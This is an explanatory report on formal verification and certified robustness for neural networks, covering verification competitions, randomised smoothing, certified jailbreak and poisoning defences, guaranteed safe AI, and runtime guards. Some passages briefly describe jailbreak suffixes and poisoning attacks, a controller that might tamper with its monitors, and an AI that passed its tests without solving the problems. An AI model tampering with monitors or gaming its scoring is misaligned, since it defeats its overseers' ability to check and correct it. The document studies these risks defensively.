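This was a big advance, because earlier specialised verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units. The counterexample in the last row revealed a mismatch with the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to correct it by retraining. However, the proofs cover only the advice, and whether following it prevents a collision also depends on how aircraft move.

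### What verifiers could prove by 2026

The same aircraft networks are now easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers on a shared set of problems. Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of just under two minutes per problem. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

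The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94% success rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because the entrants voted on which sets of problems to include. The table shows the winner's results on some of these sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
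|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Power flow in electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

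The power-flow networks are the closest to the imaginary grid controller. They predict how to run a grid for a given pattern of demand. The specifications limit how far a prediction may break the grid's physical constraints, such as line capacity or permitted voltage, when demand varies around one known pattern. The problems' designers chose settings at which a simple automated search found no violations, but α,β-CROWN found six that a red team relying on that search would have missed.

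Each of these proofs covers only a small region, so an operator would have to join many regions to cover every pattern of demand. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If two regions were enough to span the range of each input, a network with 22 inputs would need about four million regions, and the largest power-flow network, with 402 inputs, would need about 10¹²¹.

Verifiers therefore do best with either a small network or a small region of inputs. The control-task problems cover every state within fixed limits, but their networks have at most six inputs. VGGNet16 is far larger, and each of its 18 problems covers only changes to a single photograph, with anywhere from one pixel to all of them allowed to change.

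Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Angell and colleagues tested, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGGNet16. Language models are also transformers, which multiply signals together in ways that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The winner still left 77 of 200 problems unsolved, although the designers had also removed the easiest problems.

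### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One verifier gave 955 such answers, after a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The winner gave one, in a set of problems that included some with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

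A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 of the vision transformer properties, 77 more than the competition's winner. But the designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. Ladner and colleagues warn that these test problems may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a computer that rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues added checks to Reluplex to limit this problem but did not claim that its results were guaranteed to be sound.

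These doubts limit what an operator can conclude from a proof. Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, an operator with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about a verifier has to start with an estimated failure probability of at least one in a thousand, however strong the theorem is. Failure-free operation would then lower that estimate.

A good solution is for the verifier to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. The organisers hope eventually to require this from every entrant. Checkable proofs would also make it less important who wrote the verifier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems with no penalties, but a grid operator would probably prefer a checkable proof to a good record in one competition.

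### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee than exact verification, but it doesn't examine a network's structure, so it works on networks that are too large to verify exactly. The method adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer had a clear lead.

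Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the method can tolerate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. In its simpler form, which allows for all the remaining probability going to a single rival answer, the safe radius is

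R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every input.

The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.8σ. If the tester will accept only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the radius shrinks slightly, to 3.5σ. Such high confidence is easy to reach here because the tester generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

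However, the certified changes are small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was correct and provably stable on 49% of test images for changes smaller than 0.5. If an attacker spread a change of that size evenly over all 150,528 colour values in an image, each value would move by about a third of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Fog or a sticker on a road sign changes an image far more. The guarantee also applies only to the combined answer, so the system must run the network many times for every decision.

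A stable answer can also be wrong, so an air-defence network could have a valid certificate for classifying an airliner as hostile. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the same kind of certificate to measure the strength of attacks, by finding how large a region around a misleading image was certain to get the same wrong label.

### Certificates for language models

These methods are harder to apply to text because a small change, such as adding "not" to an order, can reverse its meaning. Researchers have adapted some of them to language models, but each resulting certificate has a narrow scope.

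Some certificates cover changes to a prompt. SmoothLLM defends against attacks that add a specially designed string of characters to a harmful request. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee, which assumes that changing at least k characters of the added string always disables the attack.

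If a randomly changed copy is harmless with probability a, the defence works when at least half of the N copies are harmless. With a = 80% and N = 100, it fails less than once in ten billion attempts. But if the attack survives changes better than expected and a is only 40%, the defence works just 3% of the time. The low failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about the attacker. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to survive the changes with a small probability ε. This is more believable, but someone still has to estimate ε for attacks nobody has seen. Manipulation over several turns of conversation remains a separate threat.

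Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete parts of the prompt at random instead. They keep its fixed structure, such as standing instructions, and delete only from the part an attacker could have written. This produces a guarantee because an attack can influence only the copies that contain a changed word. Suppose the part open to attack has 100 words, each copy keeps ten, and the attacker has changed three. About 73% of the copies will contain none of the changed words, so the attack can influence at most about 27% of the votes. If the attacker changes ten words, only about 33% of the copies are unaffected, and the attack could swing the majority.

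In tests on Llama-3, the method reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result, not a certified limit. The certificate covers only prompts within a limited number of changes of a given prompt, and an attacker can write a new one. Angell and colleagues found that even an ordinary rewording can make a harmful answer far more likely. A full rewording would usually change too many words for this kind of certificate to cover.

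*Shh, don't say that!* takes a different approach and limits what a model can say in response to any prompt at all. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) pairs the main model L with a guide model G that knows only the permitted subject, such as tax. When L proposes an answer y to a prompt x, the system accepts it only if L's probability for y is at most c times G's. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then refuses. On each try, the chance of producing and accepting y is at most c × G(y), so

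probability of answering y ≤ T × c × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side because G doesn't take it as input, so no wording of the prompt can raise the limit. This is a worst-case guarantee on the probability of a given answer. If G gives one particular weapon recipe a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, c is 10²⁰ and T is 5, the system will produce that exact text with a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

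But the same recipe can appear in many wordings. If there were 10²⁰ equally improbable versions, the limits on their probabilities would add up to more than 1, which guarantees nothing. The method is also better at keeping a tax assistant off the subject of weapons than at keeping its tax advice correct. A grid controller's most dangerous outputs are ordinary grid commands given at the wrong time, and a guide model trained on grid operations would not assign them low probabilities.

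Another certificate protects against tampering with the training data, which could matter to a military buyer worried about planted faults. An established method for classifiers divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote, so changing one training example affects only one model. If the winning answer leads by 60 votes to 39, an attacker who altered ten examples could narrow the lead to 50 to 49 but not reverse it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why this method doesn't carry over directly to written answers. A model writes one piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so a guarantee for the tenth piece fails if the attacker has changed the third. Requiring every piece to stay the same would also be too strict, since many changes are harmless.

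The verification competition also included a language task, but the proofs applied only to a classifier with 4,000 parameters. They didn't cover the separate language model that first turned each sentence into a list of numbers. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 specifications.

### Complexity and specification

In 2018, Christiano named two main obstacles to verification: verifying an interesting model is extremely hard, and it's unclear what to verify. He thought both might be surmountable.

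On complexity, he points out that developers can train a model to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever model they get. They can also choose an easy property that the model satisfies by a wide margin, so that even loose bounds are enough to prove it.

Current results give both ideas some support. Verifiers already benefit from training methods designed to make networks provably stable, but these methods reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one such classifier for small photographs that gets 83.5% of test images right and is provably stable on 66.0% when each colour value can change by two steps out of 255. For changes of eight steps, the figures for a similar network are 57.2% and 35.5%. But this kind of stability isn't the sort of easy property Christiano has in mind. Better evidence for slack comes from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that never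 splits a problem into cases, which produced 544 proofs, more than a quarter as many as the winner.

Specification is harder. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can express them as formulas. Even precise specifications can be wrong. In the 2017 aircraft tests, 35 of 36 networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice. The experts then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

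Christiano's main suggestion is to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, judging whether the fast model's outputs are acceptable. The slow model wouldn't need to run during deployment, so it could take far longer over each judgement than a working controller could. Verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to the fast one. If developers could build a stronger overseer out of a trusted weaker one, they could repeat the process with increasingly capable models. They would still need a trustworthy first model, perhaps one that handled only a narrow range of questions.

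His other suggestion is to do without a specification in the usual sense and treat a proof as a contest with an attacker who has extra powers. In the tiny network above, interval bounds in effect let the attacker set both ReLUs to 1 at once, which no real input can do. If that attacker can't break a limit, no real input can. Developers could similarly extend a catastrophe detector to judge impossible situations like this one, then show that the stronger attacker still can't cause a catastrophe. Christiano doesn't consider any of these ideas satisfactory on its own.

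Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the specification problem seemed to rule out verification unless it was combined with other methods, because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. He accepted that using a slow trusted model might work in theory but expected it to be very expensive. Most verification methods assume that checking the specification takes little time or computation, which isn't true of a slow model. Developers would also need a way to extend the model's judgements to every possible input.

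Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. Shah was more worried about the number of checks. He guessed that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more of them than training does, and that the gap would widen as the environment became more complex. Christiano replied that verification might add little computation if the property was easy and the task was hard, so that nearly all of a model's capacity went into the task and a small adjustment to almost any model would make it satisfy the property. Shah agreed that his objection didn't always apply and so wasn't a clear obstruction.

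Engineers can write down much of what a grid controller must never do, because line capacities and permitted voltage ranges are numbers. The air-defence network must never label a friendly aircraft as hostile, but nobody can define "friendly" in terms of radar readings, which is why the task needs a neural network.

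## Can a proof cover the whole deployment?

A proof about a neural network covers only the network's outputs. Operators also need to know how those outputs will affect a power grid or a battlefield, so a guarantee for a whole deployment has to cover the surroundings too. Railway engineers have successfully used proofs about hand-written software that controls trains. Since 2024, a group of AI researchers has wanted to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI systems, which would require a mathematical model of the world around those systems.

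### A driverless metro line

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 without drivers. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers describe mathematically what a program must do, then add detail in stages until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), published by the distributor of the method's main tool, reports that the project had over 110,000 lines of B. These became 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work.

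As a simplified example of how the proofs work, suppose a railway consists of numbered blocks of track, and two trains must never be in the same block. The engineers write this rule as an invariant, a statement that must always be true. They also write down each operation the program can perform and the conditions for performing it. For instance, the program may let a train into a block only if the block is empty. They then prove two things.

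1. The invariant is true when the program starts.
2. If the invariant is true before an operation, and the operation's conditions are met, the invariant is still true afterwards.

Together, these proofs show that the invariant still holds after any sequence of operations, however long or unusual. Further proofs show that each more detailed version of the program still does what the previous version did.

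The proofs replaced unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. The B method doesn't require unit tests, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Method B and the software production process*, but engineers still need integration tests once the software runs on real hardware. On line 14 they also ran functional tests and tests on site. None of these tests found a bug after the proofs were finished. No bugs appeared in the first years of service either, and the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

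That record is weak evidence on its own. Nine years is about 79,000 hours, even counting the nights, and by the rule of three this supports only the claim that failures occur less than about once every 26,000 hours. Any claim of a much lower failure rate has to rest on the proofs.

The metro was also unusually easy to specify. Trains stay on their tracks, engineers have a complete map of the line, and a train can stop if its situation is uncertain. But the proofs still depend on facts about the physical world. A train travelling at 80 kilometres per hour stops in about 247 metres if its brakes slow it by one metre per second every second. If grease on the rails reduces that rate to 0.7, the train needs 353 metres. A program that provably keeps trains 300 metres apart could then allow a collision, and someone would have to measure the braking to discover the problem.

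Other industries have also proved properties of critical software. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list several examples in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, which argues for proofs about the software in artificial organs. Some of them work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the argument. Airbus showed that flight-control software on the A340 and A380 was free of certain arithmetic and memory faults, which is much narrower than showing that the aircraft will fly safely. At the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, a theorem prover confirmed that the design of the reactor shutdown software matched its written requirements. Before NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1, formal analysis found five timing faults in its control software, but faults of the same kind later interrupted its operations in flight.

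### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI, which they call guaranteed safe AI. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarises its three parts.

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It can include several competing theories, each with a probability.
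- **Safety specification.** A statement of which states of the world are unacceptable.
- **Verifier.** A procedure that checks whether the system's actions could violate the specification in the world model. If they can't, or if the probability is low enough, the verifier issues a certificate that other people can check.

The proposal ranks possible versions of each part by strength. The weakest option for the world model is to have no explicit one, which leaves all assumptions about the world hidden in the training data. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is somewhat better, and causal models that experts have checked are better again. Models that somebody has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank near the top. Specifications range from none at all to a complete account of what people want. Verification ranges from ordinary tests, through statistical bounds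 that may become reliable only with unlimited data or computation, up to full proof. Strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a perfect proof about a poor simulator establishes only how the simulator behaves.

Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop the tools for this approach.

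### A certificate for a power grid

A grid controller suits the proposal fairly well, because its limits are numbers and engineers have good equations for how electricity flows. Suppose two identical lines bring power to a city. Each can carry 600 megawatts, and demand never exceeds 900. The city also has two local power stations of 200 megawatts each. The specification requires that neither line is ever overloaded, even if the other fails without warning.

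A controller can meet this specification by always running enough local generation to keep imports at or below 600 megawatts. At the peak demand of 900 megawatts, it needs 300 megawatts from the local stations, which can supply 400. If one line fails, the other carries at most 600. This argument covers every level of demand from zero to the peak, including levels that no one tested.

It also depends on every number in the world model.

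| Assumption | Possible breach | Load on the remaining line if one line fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is at most 900 MW | A heatwave raises it to 1,050 MW | 650 MW, over the 600 MW limit |
| Each line can carry 600 MW | Hot weather lowers the limit to 540 MW | 600 MW, over the new limit |
| Both local stations run when needed | One is out of service at peak demand | 700 MW, over the 600 MW limit |

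If each of the three assumptions is false on one day in 10,000, at least one could be false on as many as three days in 10,000, or about once every nine years. A city would lose power only if a line also failed on such a day, but hot weather makes all of these problems more likely at once. The operator would therefore still have to estimate how often rare conditions occur, although the certificate would make that problem smaller.

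The specification also has a loophole. A controller could keep both lines within their limits by disconnecting the whole city. Engineers therefore have to add a requirement to keep the power on, and then decide which customers lose it first when the two requirements conflict. Because that decision affects hospitals and heating, the specification has to include value judgments as well as physical limits.

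### A certificate for a military unit

Some rules for an armed unit are just as easy to write down. Engineers could try to prove that a drone never fires outside a marked area, or never fires without an authorisation code from a human. The first proof would assume that the drone can locate itself accurately, which an enemy can prevent by jamming or faking satellite signals.

The laws of war are much harder to formalise. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To turn the second rule into a formula, someone would have to put a number on the advantage and decide how many civilian deaths it justifies. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether a person carrying a box is taking part may depend on what they intend to do with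 it. *Science of Safe AI* lists military applications among the areas where safety is particularly difficult to define.

Developers could replace the legal rule with a measurable one, such as "fire only if the recognition network estimates a less than 1% chance that the target is a civilian". A verifier might well prove that the unit obeys this rule. But the proof wouldn't show that the estimate is accurate, and the network could give a farmer with a shovel a less than 1% chance of being a civilian.

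### A bound when the true model is unknown

Bengio and colleagues address the case where nobody knows which world model is right. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, exactly one of them correct. A majority vote could be dangerous if the correct member is in the minority. Acting on the most pessimistic member's risk estimate would be safe, since the true risk can't exceed it, but a large committee will usually include someone who predicts disaster from every action.

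The solution is to consider only theories that remain plausible. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted them well and lowers the others. The method ranks the theories by current weight and shortlists a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory predicts.

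Suppose a grid controller is considering a command, and four theories about the grid remain.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of a blackout | On the shortlist at α = 1% | At α = 0.5% | At α = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.0001% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.9% | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.1% | 90% | No | No | Yes |
| **Bound** | | | **0.1%** | **20%** | **90%** |

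The weighted average of the four predictions is about 0.28%. If theory C is true, both that average and the bound at α = 1% are far too low.

The theorem shows how small α has to be. Let P be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the highest chance of error the operator will accept.

1. Misleading evidence can reduce the true theory's weight, but the chance that its weight ever falls below δP is at most δ.
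2. All the weights together add up to 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α is on the shortlist.
3. If α is less than δP, the true theory therefore stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

This result holds even when observations aren't independent, so it applies to a controller whose own actions affect what it sees next. If the true theory started with a weight of one in 1,000 and the operator wants 99% confidence, α has to be below one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simpler rule works for independent observations once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much that is.

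The guarantee requires extreme caution. An operator who wants a 99% chance of ten years without a failure could allow a 0.5% chance that the true theory drops off the shortlist and a 0.5% chance that any of the 3.65 billion decisions causes a failure. The controller could then give a command only if the risk was below about 1.4 in a trillion under every shortlisted theory. A single far-fetched theory with a higher estimate would block the command, and a grid, unlike a train, can't be made safe by stopping it.

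Bengio and colleagues saw this problem even in a simple test. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with random payouts, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a payout was too high. The agent was given 1,024 theories about the reward pattern, one of which was true, and made up to 25 choices. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every choice, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the simple average of all the theories. Since each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee here unless α is below about 0.001.

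The assumptions are also demanding, since the true theory has to be on the list from the start with a weight above zero. If it is missing and the observations are independent, the weight goes to the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Ordinary data contain few disasters, so the closest theory may still be wrong about disasters. Bengio and colleagues would like to use partial theories, which would avoid the need for one correct model of everything, but they don't yet have bounds for them. They also leave open how to calculate the weights quickly, how to find the most cautious plausible theory while the system is running, and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be given a probability. In practice, neural networks would have to estimate the bound, and the agent might learn to exploit their errors.

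One of their points applies to a controller that might tamper with its monitors. While the monitors work, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the monitors have recorded harm" make identical predictions, so no amount of data from that period can show which is right. A cautious guardrail therefore keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any monitor has failed. A system that had only learned to avoid recorded harm would have no reason to leave the monitors alone.

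### Proving that the risk is small

He and his colleagues think that engineers should stop trying to prove that complex machines are always safe. They point out that despite decades of progress, nobody has proved that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic. They argue that an explicit world model misses rare situations if it is too simple. If engineers widen it to include every rare situation, it also includes many that can't happen, which makes the bound on the risk too high to be useful.

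They propose provable probabilistic safety, in which developers prove that the overall failure probability is below a threshold θ and lower the threshold as the system improves. The plan combines proof and statistics. Engineers choose a set of situations, Ω, in which they can prove that the system never fails. They then sample from the situations outside Ω and show that

measured failure rate + sampling error + machine error + environment error < θ.

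The machine error is the error in the estimated risk caused by differences between the real machine and its simulated copy. The environment error is the error caused by differences between the real surroundings and the simulated ones.

Proving that a system is safe in some situations can greatly reduce the testing it needs. Suppose the proof covers all but one in a million of the situations a grid controller meets, and the target is one failure in a billion. The controller then needs to succeed in only 99.9% of the remaining situations. About 3,000 failure-free trials in those situations would show this, compared with three billion trials without the proof.

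But those trials have to cover the right situations. An operator could show that only one situation in a million falls outside Ω by recording three million situations and finding none outside. The operator would have no real examples from outside Ω to test, so they would have to be generated in a simulator. If the simulator leaves out an event that occurs once in ten million situations and always causes a failure, the true risk is a hundred times the target. He and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the machine and environment errors, but no general method can yet establish either to one part in a billion. Their plan seems more promising for self-driving cars, where a fleet records many minor crashes to learn from, than for a system whose first failure would be a disaster.

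### How far a world model can be trusted

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly object to the world model. No model includes everything, and a proof cannot reveal what the model leaves out. Malhotra and colleagues, who strongly favour proofs, accept that a proof is only as good as the requirements and model it relies on. A proof might well have shown that the Boeing 737 MAX software met its written requirements, because the software pushed the nose down exactly as they specified.

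Testing, like proof, depends on assumptions about the world, and testers often don't know what those assumptions are. To prove something about a system, engineers have to write down the assumptions the proof depends on. Malhotra and colleagues recommend keeping a register of every assumption and using monitors to watch the unproven ones during operation. In the grid example, the operator could track demand, line temperature and the state of both power stations, and treat the certificate as suspended when any of them leaves its permitted range. This works only for assumptions that somebody has listed and that a sensor can check in time.

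People are harder to model than power lines, because a model of how operators, customers or enemies usually behave can fail as soon as they behave differently. An alternative is to assume a limit on what they can do, but nothing about their intentions, and prove that the system is safe whatever they do within that limit. For example, suppose a controller reads the same voltage from seven sensors and uses the middle value. If an intruder controls at most three sensors, then whatever they send, the middle value always lies within the range of readings from the sensors they don't control. This guarantee no longer holds if the intruder gains control of a fourth sensor.

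This method becomes less useful as the assumed opponent becomes more powerful. A drone that must be safe against any movement by anyone nearby may never be able to take off. An air-defence network has to act on a judgement about what a pilot intends, because an airliner and a bomber could follow the same path for several minutes. A proof can bound what the network does with that judgement but can't ensure that the judgement is correct.

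Engineers still have to test the world model, but this can be easier than testing the controller itself. They can test a transformer or a circuit breaker thousands of times in a laboratory, but they can't stage thousands of regional blackouts. They can also reuse the model when they replace a controller. The new controller has no record of safe operation, but a verifier could check it against the same model, and Malhotra and colleagues note that engineers need to redo only the proofs that a change breaks. A new controller might still push the grid into conditions where nobody has tested the model, so some testing would have to continue.

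The parts may also interact in ways that no laboratory test shows, and in a cascade these interactions matter most. If two protective relays react to each other's actions, engineers can't predict the result from accurate models of each relay unless they also model the connection between them.

### Letting AI write the proofs

The labor required has always been a major obstacle to formal proof. One example from Malhotra and colleagues is a system that advises crews on whether a helicopter can land on a moving warship. It needed roughly 150 proofs about its specification and 9,000 about its code. At an hour each, the code proofs alone would take an engineer about five years.

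Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect AI systems to do most of this work. This is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI if a simple program can check the finished proof. AI tools have already made verifiers easier to build, as Claude Code's work on Vibecheck showed.

Faster proofs don't solve the specification problem, though, and could make it easier to overlook. An AI could produce all 9,000 code proofs overnight, but people would still have to decide whether the specification describes a safe landing. If the AI also helps to write the specification, it may make its own task easier than it should be. In the grid example, assuming that lines never fail would make the overload rule much easier to prove. An assumption that can never be true, such as negative demand, would make every conclusion provable. A proof checker would accept proofs based on either assumption. The *Singapore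 Consensus* (2025), an agreed list of research priorities in AI safety, describes a similar real case in which an AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems.

AI could also write ordinary software that is easier to verify than a neural network. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a method that extracts what a network has learned and rewrites it as formally verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother. A grid controller's rules for balancing supply and demand may be like the rocket program, but recognising a hostile aircraft from a noisy radar picture is probably closer to recognising a face.

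### Guarantees for present systems

More than a hundred researchers and officials from 11 countries attended the April 2025 conference behind the *Singapore Consensus*. They agreed that quantitative guarantees could eventually provide the kind of assurance that exists for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But they concluded that current models and methods do not allow strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. They also noted that a guarantee can cover some parts of a system and leave the others to human control, which is roughly what the engineers of line 14 did.

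*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also points towards narrow guarantees. For the paper, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research identified the most important work in AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The aim is to provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation, although independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Preventing a specific action is a much smaller goal than certifying everything a system might do to the world. It is also more realistic, because engineers can define "no data leaves this computer except through this channel" without modelling what happens outside the computer.

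## Can a simple, verified safeguard bound an unverified system?

Engineers can prevent specific harmful actions by an AI controller without understanding how it works. In an approach called runtime assurance, they leave the complex controller unverified and put a much simpler program, the guard, between it and the machinery. The guard includes a small monitor that checks whether each proposed command would leave the machinery in a state it can recover from, and a simple backup that takes over if it wouldn't. Only the guard has to be proved correct. The protection is weaker if the controller and the guard can fail for the same reason, and it may be worth little if no safe fallback exists.

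### A drone and a boundary

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a marked area. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position and a conventional guidance system can override the AI, so the safeguard needs no machine learning.

Suppose a drone is flying straight towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. The backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. The brakes take half a second to respond, which adds 10 metres, and the measured position may be wrong by 3 metres. To guarantee that the drone stops in time, the backup must take over at least 63 metres from the boundary. The monitor checks ten times a second.

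1. The drone is 64 metres from the boundary, and the controller proposes to continue at the same speed.
2. The monitor calculates that the drone would be 62 metres away at the next check.
3. This is less than 63 metres, so the monitor rejects the command.
4. The backup takes over at 64 metres and stops the drone with at least a metre to spare.
5. The controller regains control when it proposes a command that keeps the drone recoverable, such as turning back.

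The proof has the same form as the one for the Paris metro. The drone starts in a recoverable state, meaning the backup can stop it in time. The monitor allows only commands that keep the drone in such a state, and otherwise the backup takes over. The drone therefore never crosses the boundary, even if its controller is a neural network that nobody understands. But the proof depends on the assumptions about braking and position, which a strong tailwind or fake satellite signals could make false.

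A guard can also correct a command instead of rejecting it. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for laboratories where an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The guard then chooses the command closest to the AI's proposal that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. For a drone that could change speed instantly, h could be the distance to the boundary, and the rule would limit its approach speed to γh. If γ is 0.5 per second and the boundary is 20 metres away, the limit is 10 metres per second. A proposed speed of 8 passes unchanged, while the guard reduces a proposed 15 to 10. The limit shrinks as the drone gets closer, so it never reaches the boundary.

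One military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, at the last moment before a predicted collision, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. These rescues show that a simple backup can work in a fast combat aircraft, but estimating its failure probability also requires knowing how often it should have acted and didn't. The ground is an unusually easy hazard to guard against, since it doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance.

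### Shared causes of failure

Suppose a controller issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one unsafe command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command gets through at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 1,100 years.

Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a faulty sensor that both of them read. The rate becomes

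10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or about once in 11 years.

| Share of unsafe commands with a shared cause | Hourly rate if the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the others | Hourly rate if it misses 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

Once 1% of unsafe commands have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, making the monitor a hundred times better has almost no effect. It is also hard to show that this share is small. By the rule of three, a tester would need to see about 300 unsafe commands, none with a shared cause, to be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, that would take about 34 years. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle with duplicate programs. An opponent can make the problem worse by attacking a sensor that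 both the controller and the monitor use.

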